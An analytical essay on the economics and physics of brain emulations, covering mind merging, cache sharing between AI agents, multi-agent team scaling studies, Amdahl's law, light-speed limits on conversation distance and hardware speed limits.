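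Sotala and Valpola favour an account of attention in which each area of the cortex settles on one interpretation of its input, and activity in neighbouring areas can affect which one. The areas therefore tend to converge on the same object. Two directly connected brains would probably converge too, so the owner would be paying for two emulations to get one train of thought. To allow several trains of thought at once, Sotala and Valpola propose an artificial extension of the cortex that keeps several sets of activity separate but lets them share the same memories. This is much more speculative, since nobody knows why people have only one train of thought.

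Joining minds with a high-bandwidth link would not necessarily make the combined mind faster. If each of its 200 million fibres carried one bit a second, the corpus callosum would carry about five million times as much information as speech. Yet people with an intact corpus callosum think and act at about 10 bits a second.

Joining would also be slow, because each brain would have to learn from experience what the other's signals meant. Sotala and Valpola expect a living brain to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to integrate with an artificial extension. If two emulations needed one subjective year, running both would cost $140 million at $8,000 an hour each, or $35,000 if each ran on a single $2-an-hour chip. The owner could then copy the result. But this depends on accurate update rules, and Sotala and Valpola say nobody knows what kind of merger would leave the resulting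 mind sane.

Joining two minds would also worry an employer that wanted a particular person's judgement, because the result would be a new person with no record to check who knew both people's secrets. Two people who agree on a goal in general terms can also discover, once they share everything they know, that they meant different things by it.

Joining recent copies of one person might avoid most of these difficulties. Their connections start out identical, so engineers could try adding together the changes each copy's experience had made to them. A spur's discoveries would then outlast it without anyone writing them down. But even after an hour apart, two copies might have used the same neurons to store different memories.

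### What AI systems can share

AI developers routinely combine learning in this way. To train a large model, they put a copy on each of many groups of chips and feed each copy different text. Each copy calculates how its connections should change, and the system averages those changes and applies the result to every copy before the next step, so every copy learns from all the text. The method works because the copies are identical at the start of each step and the changes are tiny.

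Averaging can also work after longer separations. In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues took several image-recognition models that had started from the same trained network and then been trained further in different ways. Averaging their connection strengths often produced a model more accurate than any of them. Nobody has shown that averaging would work for brains, whose update rules did not evolve to make it possible.

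In practice, AI agents communicate more like people. According to Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, the agents in every deployed team still communicate in text. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in a cache that it uses when writing. An agent that sends only text discards these results, so the recipient has to compute its own.

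Deng and colleagues tested whether one copy of a small model could use another's cache. One copy read a passage, and the other read the same passage with the answer to a question blanked out. On its own, the second copy answered 18% of questions correctly, compared with 66.5% when it could see the full passage. When the researchers replaced parts of its cache with very similar entries, it answered almost none correctly. When it kept its own cache and could also consult the other copy's, it needed only a little extra training to become as accurate as if it had read the missing words itself.

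Here too, communication works better when the sender and receiver are similar. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes joining one agent's cache to another's, an approximation that holds when both agents have the same connection strengths and record word order in the same way. In Deng and colleagues' tests, sharing between unrelated models failed completely. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, had more success by training a translator for each pair of models. When only the sender had seen the problem, sharing caches beat sending text in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair.

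A better score does not prove that the receiver understood the message. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) tested this by replacing the message with one about a different problem. In one test on difficult mathematics, internal messages raised a model's score by 15 percentage points, but 8.3 of those points remained after the swap, so more than half the gain did not depend on what the sender had worked out. Deng and colleagues cite a controlled study in which internal messages matched text but never beat it. Anyone who joins two emulations should run the same check by connecting one of them to the wrong partner and measuring how much of the benefit remains.

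### When a team beats one worker

For now, teams of AI agents have to co-ordinate in words, as emulations would. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared such teams with single agents in 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation, allowing each side a similar amount of computation. The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a team with a co-ordinator had a success rate of 63%, compared with 35% for a single agent, because its members could look into different sources at once.

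In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, laid out the stone and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that all of them could already see, and it used much of its budget on messages. Kim and colleagues put the overhead of co-ordination at 58% to 515%, relative to a single agent.

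They also found that teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is uncertain, since their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results, and newer AI models may behave differently. But better workers plausibly gain less from colleagues, and an emulated expert would presumably be a good worker.

Bigger teams also cost more in total. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, which they treat as the most efficient size. But the total number of tokens, which the customer pays for, kept rising as the team grew. The number of pairs who might need to talk rises from 28 with eight agents to 496 with 32.

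Some work has to wait for other work, even when little communication is needed. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to five agents on sets of 20 programming tasks, already divided among them. If 90% of the work can proceed in parallel, five agents can finish at most 3.6 times as fast as one. If only 20% can, the limit is 1.2 times. The teams mostly stayed at or below these limits, and adding agents gave almost no speed-up on the most sequential tasks.

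An owner could often avoid the problem by running one emulation faster instead of running several. If hardware cost rises in proportion to speed, one emulated programmer at N = 8 costs the same as eight at N = 1. The single programmer needs no meetings and never has to read a colleague's notes. Hanson expects programmers and managers to be among the fastest ems, and imagines a very fast individual or small team spending a subjective lifetime on one piece of software. A fast manager could also talk to several slower subordinates in turn, speaking to one while the others think about their replies.

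### Waiting for the rest of the world

Speed helps only with the part of a job that the emulation does itself. If p is the share of the original time that speeds up and N is the speed-up, the whole job finishes

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, with a faster worker in place of extra processors.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which the worker spends 80 thinking and 20 waiting for experiments or other people. At N = 5 the thinking takes 16 days, so the project takes 36 days and S is about 2.8. At N = 1,000 the thinking takes about two hours, but the project still takes just over 20 days. S is then about 5, less than twice its value at N = 5, even though the emulation is 200 times faster.

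| Share of time spent waiting | S at N = 5 | S at N = 100 | S at N = 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

A job reaches half its maximum speed-up when N equals p/(1 − p), because the thinking then takes exactly as long as the waiting. That happens at N = 4 if waiting makes up 20% of the original job, and at N = 99 if it makes up 1%. A thousandfold speed-up is therefore valuable mainly for work that rarely has to wait for the outside world, such as pure mathematics or writing software that the emulation can test quickly.

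During a long wait, an emulation's owner can save money by pausing it and running another on the same hardware, but an experiment it is waiting for won't finish any sooner. Short waits are harder to use because switching emulations takes time. An emulation that fills the memory of 20,000 chips would have about 80 gigabytes on each. If each chip could move 4 gigabytes a second, saving one emulation and loading another would take 40 seconds, which would waste about $440 of hardware time at $40,000 an hour. For a shorter wait, such as while a customer looks for an order number, it would be cheaper to leave the emulation idle.

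A better reply, which Sotala takes from the computer scientist John Gustafson, is that people with faster computers tend to tackle bigger problems, not just solve the old ones sooner. An emulated chemist at N = 1,000 could spend four subjective months designing the next experiment for every three hours that the current one ran. If the extra thought reduced the number of experiments needed from 40 to 20, it would halve the waiting. It is unclear how often this would happen. Some experiments are necessary because nobody can predict the result by thinking, and a second month of thought may add very little to the first.

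Dealing with ordinary humans causes particularly awkward delays. At N = 1,000, one clock hour with a human lasts 1,000 subjective hours, or about 42 days. The emulation could slow down for the meeting, but colleagues who kept running would do six weeks' work in the meantime, and the emulation would then need a much longer briefing than a spur gets. It would often do better to send a written question and pause until the answer came.

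### Distance

Fast emulations would also have trouble talking to each other over long distances. Hanson says that ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality if signals arrive within their reaction time, and that ems at a thousand times human speed must therefore be within 15 kilometres of each other. The figure follows from a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and the speed of light. At speed-up N, a subjective tenth of a second lasts 0.1/N clock seconds. In that time a signal has to reach the other emulation and return, so the greatest distance is

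d = (300,000 km/s × 0.1 s) / 2N = 15,000 km / N.

Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, which shortens the distances.

| Speed-up | Greatest distance at the full speed of light | Through optical fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 km | 10,000 km |
| 5 | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |
| 100 | 150 km | 100 km |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 10 km |
| 1,000,000 | 15 m | 10 m |

At a speed-up of N = 5, emulations in London and Rome could meet as easily as people do on a good video call. At N = 1,000, they would have to be in the same city to do so, which is one reason Hanson expects most emulations to live in a few very large cities. He also expects them to cluster at a few standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below it, because colleagues running at different speeds can't easily hold a conversation.

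These distances apply to natural conversation, but people also communicate with much longer delays. A signal from London to New York and back takes at least 37 milliseconds, or 37 subjective seconds at N = 1,000. That delay would ruin a meeting, but it is acceptable for text messages and negligible for a report that takes an hour to read.

### How fast the hardware could run

Amdahl's law and the speed of light matter much less if emulations cannot run very fast. An emulation on 20,000 current AI chips could reach only about five times human speed, far short of the millionfold range over which Hanson assumes cost rises in proportion to speed.

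The limit exists because the chips must calculate the brain's activity in order. The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and no chip can start a step until it has received data on which neurons on other chips fired in earlier steps. At speed-up N, the chips have 100/N microseconds of real time to finish each step and exchange the results.

With 86 billion neurons on 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million of them. Updating one neuron takes about 345 arithmetic operations per step, and a chip can do about 130 trillion a second at the precision required. The arithmetic alone therefore takes

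4.3 × 10^6 × 345 / (1.3 × 10^14 per second) ≈ 11 microseconds.

At N = 5, a step can last at most 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 microseconds for exchanging signals. At N = 10, the limit is 10 microseconds, so the chips would run out of time before sending anything.

The owner could spread the neurons over more chips, but that shortens only the arithmetic. Suppose exchanging signals always takes nine microseconds. Ten times as many chips would cut the arithmetic to about one microsecond, and the emulation could then run at about N = 10. The hardware would cost $400,000 an hour instead of $40,000, so each subjective hour would cost about $40,000 instead of $8,000. For a project that takes 80 subjective days of round-the-clock thinking, the extra chips would add about $60 million and save eight days. The extra speed is worth buying only if each day saved is worth more than $7 million.

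Even a fivefold speed-up may be optimistic for current hardware. In 2024, researchers simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, and the simulation ran about 120 times slower than a real brain.

However, physics does not fix the limit at five. Signals between distant parts of a living brain take several milliseconds to arrive, so chips that model distant parts could exchange results every ten steps or so instead of after each one. Specialised hardware could help much more, and Hanson assumes that ems would have it. BrainScaleS, a system developed at Heidelberg University, uses electronic circuits that behave like neurons and runs about 1,000 times faster than biology. But each of its chips has only 512 neurons, so a human brain would need about 170 million chips. At N = 1,000, a step would last a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so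 engineers would have to fit most of those chips very close together.

Hanson's speeds may therefore be possible eventually, but present hardware gives little support to his assumption that they would cost no more per subjective hour. For many jobs, a lower speed limit would hardly matter. If at least a sixth of a job consists of waiting, a speed-up of N = 5 gives at least half the benefit of unlimited speed. A low limit would matter most for Hanson's fast managers and lone programmers, because their owners would have to use teams instead and pay for the time team members spend communicating.

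### Which delays AI would share

Purpose-built AI faces the same outside delays, so an agent that finished its own part of the 100-day project instantly would still need 20 days. In work like this, a fast AI and a fairly fast emulation would deliver at similar times, but their prices would differ.

On tasks that involve little waiting, AI is already faster than an emulation on current hardware would be. Many commercial models write about 75 tokens a second. Even if a model used 30,000 tokens to reason about and write a 2,000-word memo, it would finish in under seven minutes. An emulation that needed three subjective hours for the same memo would take 36 minutes at N = 5, and would need N = 27 to match the model.

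AI also loses less time to several of the other delays. An agent can read a colleague's report in seconds. Its operator can set it aside during a short wait by storing its cache, which usually takes up gigabytes, while an emulation's state would take up more than a million gigabytes. Distance hardly affects an agent, because a message to New York and back takes about as long as writing three tokens. An emulation that used AI tools would also have to wait for them. If a tool ran for one minute, the emulation would wait five subjective minutes at N = 5 and nearly 17 subjective hours at N = 1,000.

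Researchers can find out how much speed is useful without an emulation. They could record how much of the time spent on real projects in law firms, laboratories and software companies goes to the worker's own thinking, and how much to waiting for something else. They could then give the same projects to an AI model running at several speeds and see whether the finishing times followed Amdahl's law, or whether the faster runs used the extra thinking to avoid some of the waiting. Some AI companies already charge more for faster answers from the same model, so researchers could also use their sales figures to see which customers will pay for speed.

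Engineers could test the hardware limit separately, using a made-up network with realistic statistics. The speed of a simulation depends on how many neurons it has, how often they fire and how they connect, but not on whether the wiring came from a real person. A mouse-sized network would be too small, since its 70 million neurons would fit on about 16 chips and would barely test the exchange of signals between them. If a human-sized network ran at N = 20 on specialised chips and cost no more per subjective hour than at N = 1, Hanson's assumption would look much more reasonable.
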